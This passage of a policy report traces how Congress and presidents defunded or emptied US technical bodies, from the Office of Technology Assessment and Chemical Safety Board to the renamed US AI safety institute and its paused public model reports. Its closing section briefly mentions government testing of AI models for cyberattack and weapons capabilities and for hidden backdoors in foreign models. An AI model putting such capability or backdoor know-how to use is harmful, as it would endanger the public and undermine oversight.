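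Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, had warned members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the plan. He also said that taking the money from the Library of Congress would prevent it from cataloging a quarter of its new holdings. About 30 Republicans voted for the plan anyway, judging by the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). (The Congressional Research Service's history wrongly reports that Houghton's amendment failed.)

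In the Senate, Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, wanted to close the office. On July 20, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed keeping it open with $15 million taken from cuts of one to two percent in other congressional accounts. Two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, cosponsored his amendment. It lost 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

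A committee from both chambers then settled the difference on July 27 by siding with the Senate. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), published by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reported that the negotiators agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who had called the office "a luxury". They gave the office about $3.6 million to shut down. Neither chamber could amend the compromise, so the office's supporters could save it only by defeating the entire budget for Congress.

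The office closed on September 29, 1995. Four days later, President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill that ended its funding, for an unrelated reason: he did not think Congress should finish its own budget before the rest of the government's. An identical bill became law in November.

### Which explanation fits the record?

The budget figures do not support Packard's argument that closing the office would save money. Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than the office's whole budget. Houghton and Hollings had also drawn their $15 million from money already in the bill, so keeping the office would not have raised the total.

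The symbolic value of the cut explains the closure better. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, argued that Congress should set an example by "cutting its own spending first", according to the Congressional Record (1995). Blair told Statecraft that closing the office let Republicans claim to have eliminated an entire agency, although it accounted for only about 1 percent of the legislative budget. The General Accounting Office (GAO) lost far more staff in those years, but cutting an agency's staff was a less striking example than closing one.

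Packard also argued that the office was redundant because the GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had complained of duplication in 1979. However, the Senate's appropriations committee undermined this argument in 1995 when it opposed moving the office into the Congressional Research Service. It said the two had such different purposes and methods that a merger would do substantial harm. If the committee was right, the research service could not easily have replaced the office.

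Events after the OTA closed also count against the duplication argument. Congress doubled its requests to the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government, to 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, but by 2001 the number was back to its usual level of about 22. The GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002.

The complaint about slowness was fairer. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision, and Blair accepts that lateness was a weakness. But the House committee recommended the National Academies as a substitute, and they also took about 18 months to complete a study, plus six to nine months to arrange the contract. This suggests that speed was not the members' main concern.

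Critics also said the office had lost its focus. Mack complained that it had studied estimates of health spending but never the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator that was one of the most disputed science projects of the time. Hollings replied, in the same debate in the Congressional Record (1995), that the office could study only what committees requested, and that the chairmen who favored the collider "did not want that study". He overstated the legal restriction, because the board and the director could start studies too, but committee chairs dominated the board in practice. When an earlier director drew up a list of long-term priorities, the chairs objected that it would leave less money for the studies they wanted.

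The office had a reputation for partisan bias. Its first chairman was Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and critics accused it of studying his favorite subjects and reaching his conclusions. Gingrich later called it a bureaucracy made up mostly of liberal Democrats. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so they chaired every House committee that could request a study.

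But several of the Republicans who defended the office in 1995 were conservatives who had no reason to protect a liberal agency. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, spoke for Houghton's plan, as did Curt Weldon, who chaired the subcommittee on military research and strongly supported missile defense, the subject of the office's most disputed work. Even Packard said that the office had done a good job and employed "good, solid professionals". Believing that the office was biased probably made some Republicans more willing to close it, but that belief can't explain the whole vote.

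The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office became neutral because it answered to committees led by rivals and to members of both parties, all of whom could punish it for taking sides. Neutrality made the office credible, but it also meant that no party or faction depended on it for arguments, so none had a strong reason to defend it.

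Blair gives a similar account but puts more weight on who used the office. Its regular users were committee chairs and their staff, and the election replaced the Democratic chairs. Many of the new members did not know what the office did. Blair's emphasis on its failure to win over ordinary members is notable because he worked there for years and might be expected to blame its enemies.

The votes fit this account fairly well. The office had enough goodwill to win a majority in the House against the Speaker's wishes, but no supporters who would hold up the final bill for its sake. Neutrality alone does not get an office closed, though. The Congressional Budget Office is also neutral, and the Senate's version of the same bill gave it an extra $2.6 million. Republicans needed the budget office to estimate the cost of federal mandates on the states, as a new law they had promoted required, but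 Congress could pass any bill without a technology assessment.

The most convincing explanation therefore combines two of these accounts. The new majority wanted to show that it could abolish one of Congress's own offices, and this one was small, unfamiliar to many members and not needed to pass laws. The change of party control was essential, since Democratic leaders had funded the office every year. But some Republicans tried to save it, and Reid, a Democrat, helped to close it.

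### Attempts to reopen it

The 1972 act is still in force, so Congress could restart the office simply by appropriating money, though it would have to find new board members, a director and staff. It did something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises agencies on their procedures, which it also stopped funding in 1995 and restarted in 2009 with $1.5 million.

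Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and former physicist, led the early attempts to revive the technology office. His first bill, in 2001, had 87 cosponsors but never left committee. In 2004 he proposed a similar $30 million center inside the GAO, but the House rejected it by 252 votes to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) and the Congressional Research Service.

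Holt proposed amendments in 2011 and 2014 that asked for only $2.5 million, about a tenth of the office's old budget, so cost was no longer much of an objection. One of them still lost by 248 to 164, with 217 Republicans against it and 155 Democrats in favor, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, took over the campaign to reopen the office and lost by 223 to 179 in 2016. He lost again by 236 to 191 in 2017 and by 217 to 195 in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). A writer in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, had argued in 2004 that Republicans opposed the office mainly because they believed it had passed off liberal ideas as science. The later votes divided largely by party, which is consistent with that argument. The belief that the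 office was biased may therefore have been a bigger factor in the failure to reopen it than in the original decision to close it.

Democrats did not always want to reopen the OTA either. They controlled both chambers from 2007 through 2010, but in 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office because of the cost. Congress gave the GAO $2.5 million for technology assessments instead.

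The best chance came in 2019, after Democrats had regained the House. The House passed a spending bill with $6 million to restart the office, but the final law, which the Republican Senate also had to approve, left the money out. In September, Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced matching bills to correct some of the office's old weaknesses. The bills would have let any member request a study and let staff give quick briefings without waiting for the board. Neither bill had left committee by April 2020.

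In 2018 Congress asked for an outside study of whether it needed a separate body for science advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization that advises on how government works, reported in October 2019 that Congress did need more expertise. But it recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a small office under a science adviser to help members use those agencies' work.

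The academy did not evaluate whether to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, because it thought Congress had already chosen the GAO for the job. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told a House committee that reopening the office would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had declined to do so for 25 years and might not sustain it. His caution was reasonable, but it also meant that the review never compared the GAO with a reopened office, the most obvious alternative.

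### Does the GAO team fill the gap?

The GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent science office. The team began with 49 staff and planned to grow to between 100 and 140, about the size of the Office of Technology Assessment's permanent staff. But the team also audits federal science programs and advises on the cost of large projects, so only part of it does technology assessment.

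The GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, on subjects including border biometrics, climate engineering and AI in drug development. The old office produced about 750 publications. Many of those were short papers, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the difference is still large.

The team's methods also differ from the old office's. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy group, said in 2018 that GAO reports offered fewer policy options than the old office's had, and that the agency lacked the in-house experts to advise members. It thought more money and clearer instructions could fix both problems. Blair says the GAO's work lacks the peer review and outside advice that gave the old reports their strength. He is comparing the team with his former employer, but others have also doubted whether an agency of auditors can adapt to work that involves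 forecasting and value judgments.

The GAO's technology assessment team has one political advantage because it belongs to an agency with many more users than the Office of Technology Assessment had. Committees throughout Congress rely on the GAO's audits. But no statute gives the GAO a specific duty to assess technology, so the team depends on the GAO's budget and on instructions that Congress attaches to spending bills.

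In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget almost in half, but Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget at about $812 million for fiscal year 2026. The GAO's technology assessment team had continued to publish, including an April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. Its broad studies of new technologies fill part of the gap left by the OTA. The team is a weaker substitute for the OTA analysts who stayed with a subject after publication and helped both parties work through the details of a bill.

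## How else have technical bodies been stopped or emptied?

Members of Congress debated the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in public and voted on it several times. Other technical bodies have lost their funding, members or duties with far less debate, in some cases with only one official's signature.

### Money withheld: the Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. It looks for root causes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or write rules. It has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

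Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, championed it. He feared a disaster in the United States like the one in Bhopal, India, in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed more than 2,000 people outright. The company ran similar plants in the United States (Johnson, 2017, *America's Industrial Accident Investigators*).

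President George H. W. Bush appointed three of the Chemical Safety Board's five members, but Congress did not fund the board, so it could not open. Crow (1998), in *Chemical safety board*, blames this largely on the Clinton administration, which argued that the board would duplicate the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Supporters replied that manufacturers were reluctant to give accident information to the agencies that regulated them. The board would have no power to punish anyone, and nobody could use its conclusions against a company in court.

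In April 1995 an explosion at the Napp Technologies chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, near Lautenberg's home, killed five workers. Johnson credits this accident with getting the board funded. But Congress took another two and a half years to act, and by then 79 environmental, labor and health groups had campaigned jointly for the board. The explosion gave New Jersey's politicians a reason to press for it, but probably would not have been enough without the campaign. Congress provided $4 million for fiscal year 1998, and supporters persuaded President Clinton not to cancel the money with the line-item veto, a short-lived presidential power to strike individual spending items. The board opened in January 1998 with plans for up to 15 staff.

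The chemical industry does not seem to have caused the delay. Its main trade association welcomed the board in 1998 as a better way to analyze serious accidents, and a spokesman for the oil refiners asked, "In theory, how could you oppose it?" Both spoke after the funding had passed, so they may have been accepting a result they had not wanted.

The harm from seven years without investigations is hard to measure. Once open, the board surveyed accidents in which chemicals reacted out of control, as they had at Napp, and found at least 167 over twenty years, with 108 deaths. If the board had started earlier, it might have found the pattern before 1995, but it is less clear whether anyone would have acted on it. In 2002 the board asked EPA and OSHA for tougher rules on these chemicals, and Johnson found that neither had written any by 2017.

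### Six attempts to close it

Every administration since the first President Bush's has cut the board's funding requests, according to Johnson, but Donald Trump went further in 2017 and proposed closing it. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that his fiscal year 2027 budget was his sixth attempt to close the board. The White House budget office repeated the Clinton administration's complaint about duplication and also called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's control of the executive branch.

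The Chemical Safety Board says that, by law, no other agency or executive official may direct its activities. But in its *Budget Request FY 2027*, the board followed the president's proposal and requested $0.

Congress has so far refused to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding. The Spokesman-Review reported that the White House's fiscal year 2026 proposal called for that funding to be "permanently canceled" by September 30, 2026. The House first allotted $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 in January 2026, and Trump signed it. The same bill funded several large departments, so those margins are weak evidence of support for the board itself.

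The next round began the same way, with the president asking for nothing and the House draft of May 2026 offering $8 million, a cut of $6 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On May 26, a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board sent a team to investigate. Longview's representative, the Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, sat on the committee that was about to vote on the board's budget. Eight days after the accident, the committee adopted her amendment to restore the full $14 million. The amendment had support from both parties, as Dake (2026) reported in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*.

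Eric Frumin, a union safety official who represented the Napp workers, told Johnson that the board's "lifeline has been a succession of disasters". Longview fits that description, but it may not have decided the outcome, because Congress had also restored the money the year before, when the House started from almost the same figure. Industry helped too. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

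The board's fiscal 2027 funding was still not final in early December 2026. Congress had passed a stopgap law to keep the government open through December 11, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, so the board was presumably still working at about its 2026 level. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a senator on the appropriations committee who expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March.

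### Empty seats and the quorum

The board may also run out of members. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent, and only two have been occupied since July 2025. President Joe Biden nominated the two current members, and Trump has not filled the other three seats. Both members' terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*.

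Vacancies matter because a board needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. The Chemical Safety Board's quorum is three, but when it has fewer than three members, the quorum is however many remain. Two members can therefore still run it, but only when they agree. A lone member could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). Investigators could then keep collecting evidence at Longview with nobody authorized to approve their findings.

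Something similar happened in Trump's first term. In 2020 the Chemical Safety Board's chair, Katherine Lemos, was its only member for months. She insisted that the rules of the time allowed a "quorum of one", as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* reported. Although Congress funded the board throughout, unfinished investigations piled up, some dating back to 2016, and the board did not clear the backlog until December 2023.

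### Members removed: the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether federal counterterrorism programs respect privacy and other rights. Like the Chemical Safety Board, it has five seats, but its statute requires three members for a quorum however many seats are vacant. Three vacancies, which would slow the Chemical Safety Board, therefore prevent the privacy board from opening new reviews or issuing official reports. Its staff can still continue work that members have already approved.

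Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the White House in 2004. One member resigned in 2007 after White House staff edited the board's first report, and Congress responded by making the board an independent agency from January 2008. The old members' terms ended, and the Senate confirmed no new ones until August 2012, so the independent board had no members for its first four and a half years.

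While there was no board, the National Security Agency was secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The board examined the program only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and a majority concluded that it lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The leaks probably mattered more than the board's report, but the report gave members of Congress a detailed legal argument from people who had seen the classified evidence.

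The board lacked a quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018. Both times, presidents and senators had been slow to fill the seats. In January 2025, Trump instead dismissed all three members whom Democrats had chosen. Another seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained. The board had been due to help Congress decide whether to renew Section 702, a major surveillance law set to expire in April 2026.

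Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The board's statute gives members six-year terms but does not specify whether the president needs a reason to dismiss them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful. He reasoned that Congress must have meant to protect members from such dismissals, because they could hardly oversee the president's agencies if the president could remove them for criticizing those agencies. In July 2025 an appeals court put Walton's order on hold while it considered the government's appeal. The outcome depends partly on Supreme Court rulings on when a president may remove officials.

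A lawsuit is a slow remedy when a body's members serve limited terms. The third member, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days left in her term when Trump dismissed her.

### Members removed: the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had a weaker legal basis. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in February 2022 as a committee of government officials and private experts that studied major computer intrusions. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The Review Board had no power to demand documents, and it depended on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, for staff and money.

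The Cyber Safety Review Board could still embarrass a powerful company. In 2024 it reported that a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts hosted by Microsoft had been preventable, and it criticized the company's security culture.

Late that year the board took on a larger case, the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, "effective immediately". In a memo quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told members they were welcome to reapply.

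The investigation was at an early stage. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an inquiry (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that new members would have to start almost from scratch, with only the interview notes to go on. The country therefore lost an inquiry into one of the most serious intrusions in its history and much of the experience needed to run another.

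The memo applied to every advisory committee in the department, so it gives little reason to think the administration meant to stop this inquiry. But leaving the seats empty afterward was a separate choice. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive the board, according to MeriTalk. In September 2025 Greene, a former senior official at the cybersecurity agency, still described the board as "at a fork in the road".

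In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a bill to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into statute, but Congress did not pass it. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that the board needed protection from changes of government.

A statute alone probably would not have kept the members in their seats. Huffman's memo also emptied committees that Congress had required by law, including one that advises the Coast Guard on safe navigation in the Great Lakes, according to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). A statute would have let the senators cite a legal duty when they asked for new appointments, but to protect the existing members, it would also have had to limit the reasons for dismissing them.

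### Announced and withdrawn: the Disinformation Governance Board

The Department of Homeland Security had already abandoned another board under Biden. In April 2022 it announced a Disinformation Governance Board, in which its own officials would coordinate existing work on false information that threatened security, such as Russian propaganda and smugglers' lies to migrants. The department said the board would have no operational authority.

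The announcement left most of this unclear, and the name suggested a government office that would decide what was true. Republicans compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and some civil liberties groups also objected. The board's director, Nina Jankowicz, faced a campaign of personal abuse. The department suspended the board after three weeks, and she resigned. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas abolished the board in August 2022.

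Mayorkas acted on the advice of an outside council. Michael Chertoff, a Republican former homeland security secretary, and Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic former deputy attorney general, led its review. They thought the department's work on disinformation was necessary but saw no need for a separate board. The country probably lost little, since the offices the board would have coordinated still existed.

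This is the clearest partisan case of the five, but the department made the attack much easier. It had set up the board without a statute or a clear public description, and nobody outside the department had asked for it. When the criticism came, no members of Congress, companies or professional groups had a reason to defend the board.

### Contested work given up: the health research agency

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research survived only by giving up the work that had made it enemies. Congress created it in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. It also assembled panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors, and published 19 guidelines between 1992 and 1996.

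One of these guidelines, from December 1994, covered acute low back pain. The panel, led by an orthopedic surgeon, advised that most patients recover without surgery and that few need early X-rays. Agency-funded researchers had already reported little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. Some furious spine surgeons attacked the research, formed a lobbying group and urged Congress to stop funding the agency. Sofamor Danek, which made screws for fusion operations, went to court to block the guideline but failed.

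Richard Deyo and colleagues described these events in *The Messenger under Attack* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1997). Deyo had led the back-pain research, so he was describing his own critics, but the court case is on the public record. Bradford Gray and colleagues, in *AHCPR and the Changing Politics of Health Services Research* (2003), add a partisan cause. Many of the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 were looking for agencies to cut and associated this one with President Clinton's failed health plan. The surgeons gave them a complaint from within the medical profession.

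House Republicans proposed to eliminate the agency. Other Republicans interested in health policy helped save it, including Senator Bill Frist, a heart surgeon, and Representative Bill Thomas, who chaired a health subcommittee. Medical and hospital associations also supported it. The agency lost about a fifth of its budget in fiscal year 1996 and stopped writing guidelines that year. It began paying outside research centers to review the evidence on treatments and left medical societies and insurers to turn the reviews into advice.

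In 1999 Congress renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy". The same law barred it from mandating national standards of clinical practice. These changes worked well as a way for the agency to survive. By 2002 its budget was about $300 million, more than twice what it had been after the cut.

The bargain was worse for patients because a government-convened panel could recommend against an operation without depending on the surgeons who performed it, whereas a surgeons' society has an obvious conflict of interest. The back-pain guideline's advice has held up well, and later guidelines from physicians' groups were broadly similar.

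The bargain did not protect the agency permanently. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy, as part of a reorganization of the whole department, and it laid off many of the agency's staff in the following weeks. The spine surgeons' old complaint is very unlikely to have been the reason, since the agency had not written a guideline for almost thirty years.

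### Stopping a body without voting to abolish it

Congress did not vote to abolish any of these five bodies, and in three of the cases the president or a department acted alone. Restoring a body usually takes more people than stopping it. Trump could remove three members of the privacy board in a day, but replacing them takes nominations and Senate votes. He has asked Congress six times to stop funding the Chemical Safety Board and has never got the majority he needed, but he can leave it without members in February 2027 simply by not nominating anyone.

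## What has happened to the US AI safety institute since 2023?

Since 2023, officials have renamed the US AI safety institute twice, replaced its leaders and stopped most of its public reports, all without a vote in Congress. The institute has no statute, board or members with fixed terms. By contrast, when President Trump dismissed three members of the privacy board, two of them could at least argue in court that the board's statute protected them.

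### A unit inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the direction of President Joe Biden, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days earlier. The order gave the department several tasks, including writing guidelines for testing models, but it did not establish the institute, so the institute could continue under the department's existing authority when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

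The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST. Because NIST is not a regulator, developers were probably more willing to cooperate. The choice also placed the institute's director under both the head of NIST and the commerce secretary.

The institute signed its first formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024, according to a timeline from the EA Crux Project. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That November, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

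According to NIST, the institute also drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. It joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The uncertain months of early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. The same month, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

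News reports then said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a job and have little protection against dismissal. Many of the institute's staff were at risk because it was little more than a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, and it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute. But the threat alone may have led some of the institute's staff to leave, since people who can test advanced AI models can usually find better-paid work at a company.

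In March, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement. NIST had removed the mentions of AI safety and fairness, and it asked the partners to help reduce "ideological bias" in models.

### The first renaming

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute never had the power to regulate or censor anything, so he was presumably criticizing Biden's AI policy as a whole.

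The table compares the institute's original duties, as described in the Commerce Department's founding announcement and the institute's 2024 strategy, with the mission Lutnick gave it.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread safe practices | Help industry test commercial AI systems and make them secure | Rewritten |
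| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for identifying it | No mention | Dropped |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| Guidance | Voluntary guidance on safety and testing | Voluntary guidance on security and testing | Kept, with a narrower subject |
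| Foreign models | No specific duty | Assess their abilities, their spread, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other governments | Work toward common methods with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards | Largely reversed |

In March 2024, Kelly said the institute would reduce the risks of AI models and work on watermarking, which means adding a hidden mark to text or pictures to show that AI made them. She treated watermarking as central, but the new mission did not mention it.

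Journalists disagreed about how much the renaming changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models, write guidance and serve as industry's main contact in government. A year later, Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic".

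FedScoop's account of the testing was more accurate. The 2024 joint evaluation had already concentrated on biology, hacking and safeguards, so the narrower list of risks was close to what the testers were already covering. Foreign relations changed more, because the institute had been building a network with its allies and now had orders to argue against their regulations.

It also began studying foreign models, which was a new duty. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The administration is unlikely to have given the body new work if it only wanted to wind it down.

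### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the institute. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

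The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it was grateful to Burns but had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process at the time. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but its account, unlike the department's, explains why the department would drop a director it had just picked.

The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall had also spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was an experienced manager of government science with no obvious political enemies.

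Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be true, but in April the department's spokesman had presented him as the institute's next director, and the statement that Mitchell quoted did not mention a time limit.

Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for only three weeks, also became acting director of the institute. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still had none in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

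### The halt on public reports

The institute signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, between the two departures, so the administration was not trying to stop the testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Within about two weeks, details of the new agreements had disappeared from the department's website without explanation, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tech Jack Solutions. There is no sign that the companies withdrew from the agreements, but the removal made the terms harder for outsiders to check.

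The more serious restriction came in June, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect. Gil (2026) described the instruction in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal. The institute would continue to test models and share the results inside the government.

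Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That is a reasonable argument for withholding some details, since a report on how a model breaks into computers could guide an attacker, but a weaker one for withholding whole reports. The British institute publishes some of its results while keeping its detailed methods confidential.

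The pause was only partial. On July 17 the institute released its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it had finished nine days earlier. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. This gave Congress and the public a measured estimate of how far China was behind the United States, about six months. The joint study of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI came out later in July.

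Both models were Chinese, and anyone could already download GLM-5.2 or would soon be able to download Kimi K3. The administration had asked for studies of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and it may also have seen less risk in these reports because they disclosed no American company's secrets. If so, the pause mainly affected what the public could learn about American models, which far more Americans use.

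Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Under the Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points and censored their answers. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the institute had stopped publishing such findings (Khanna, 2026). NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 evaluation supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

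In a letter on August 13, Khanna asked why Burns and Fall had left, why the documents on the testing agreements had been removed, and why the reports had been blocked. He also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by September 1. The letter put pressure on the department, but a member of the minority party normally cannot force a cabinet secretary to reply.

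He overstated one point in his first question by treating Fall as "abruptly ousted" by the White House. Earlier in the same letter, he had written that Fall resigned. The evidence that the White House removed Burns is much stronger.

### A part in the new testing framework

The executive order behind the pause, which Trump signed in early June 2026, created a second route for testing models. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

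The order gave the job of designing a classified testing process to three other agencies: the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the AI safety institute was already doing, Gil reported.

The choice had a legal argument behind it, since the institute's mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and a classified process arguably fell outside that. But the May agreements already allowed its staff to test models in classified settings, and the president could have widened its mission. The Brennan Center noted that the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The new group may therefore have needed the institute's testers more than the order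 implied.

The institute's current role within the framework is unclear. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for key documents, Cairncross's office refused in the autumn to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

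In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the institute as having a role in the framework but gave no details. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute runs the main tests or only advises the agencies that do.

Companies have not always treated the institute as their main contact, although its mission includes that role. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This was one case, and Amazon may have wanted someone who could act quickly.

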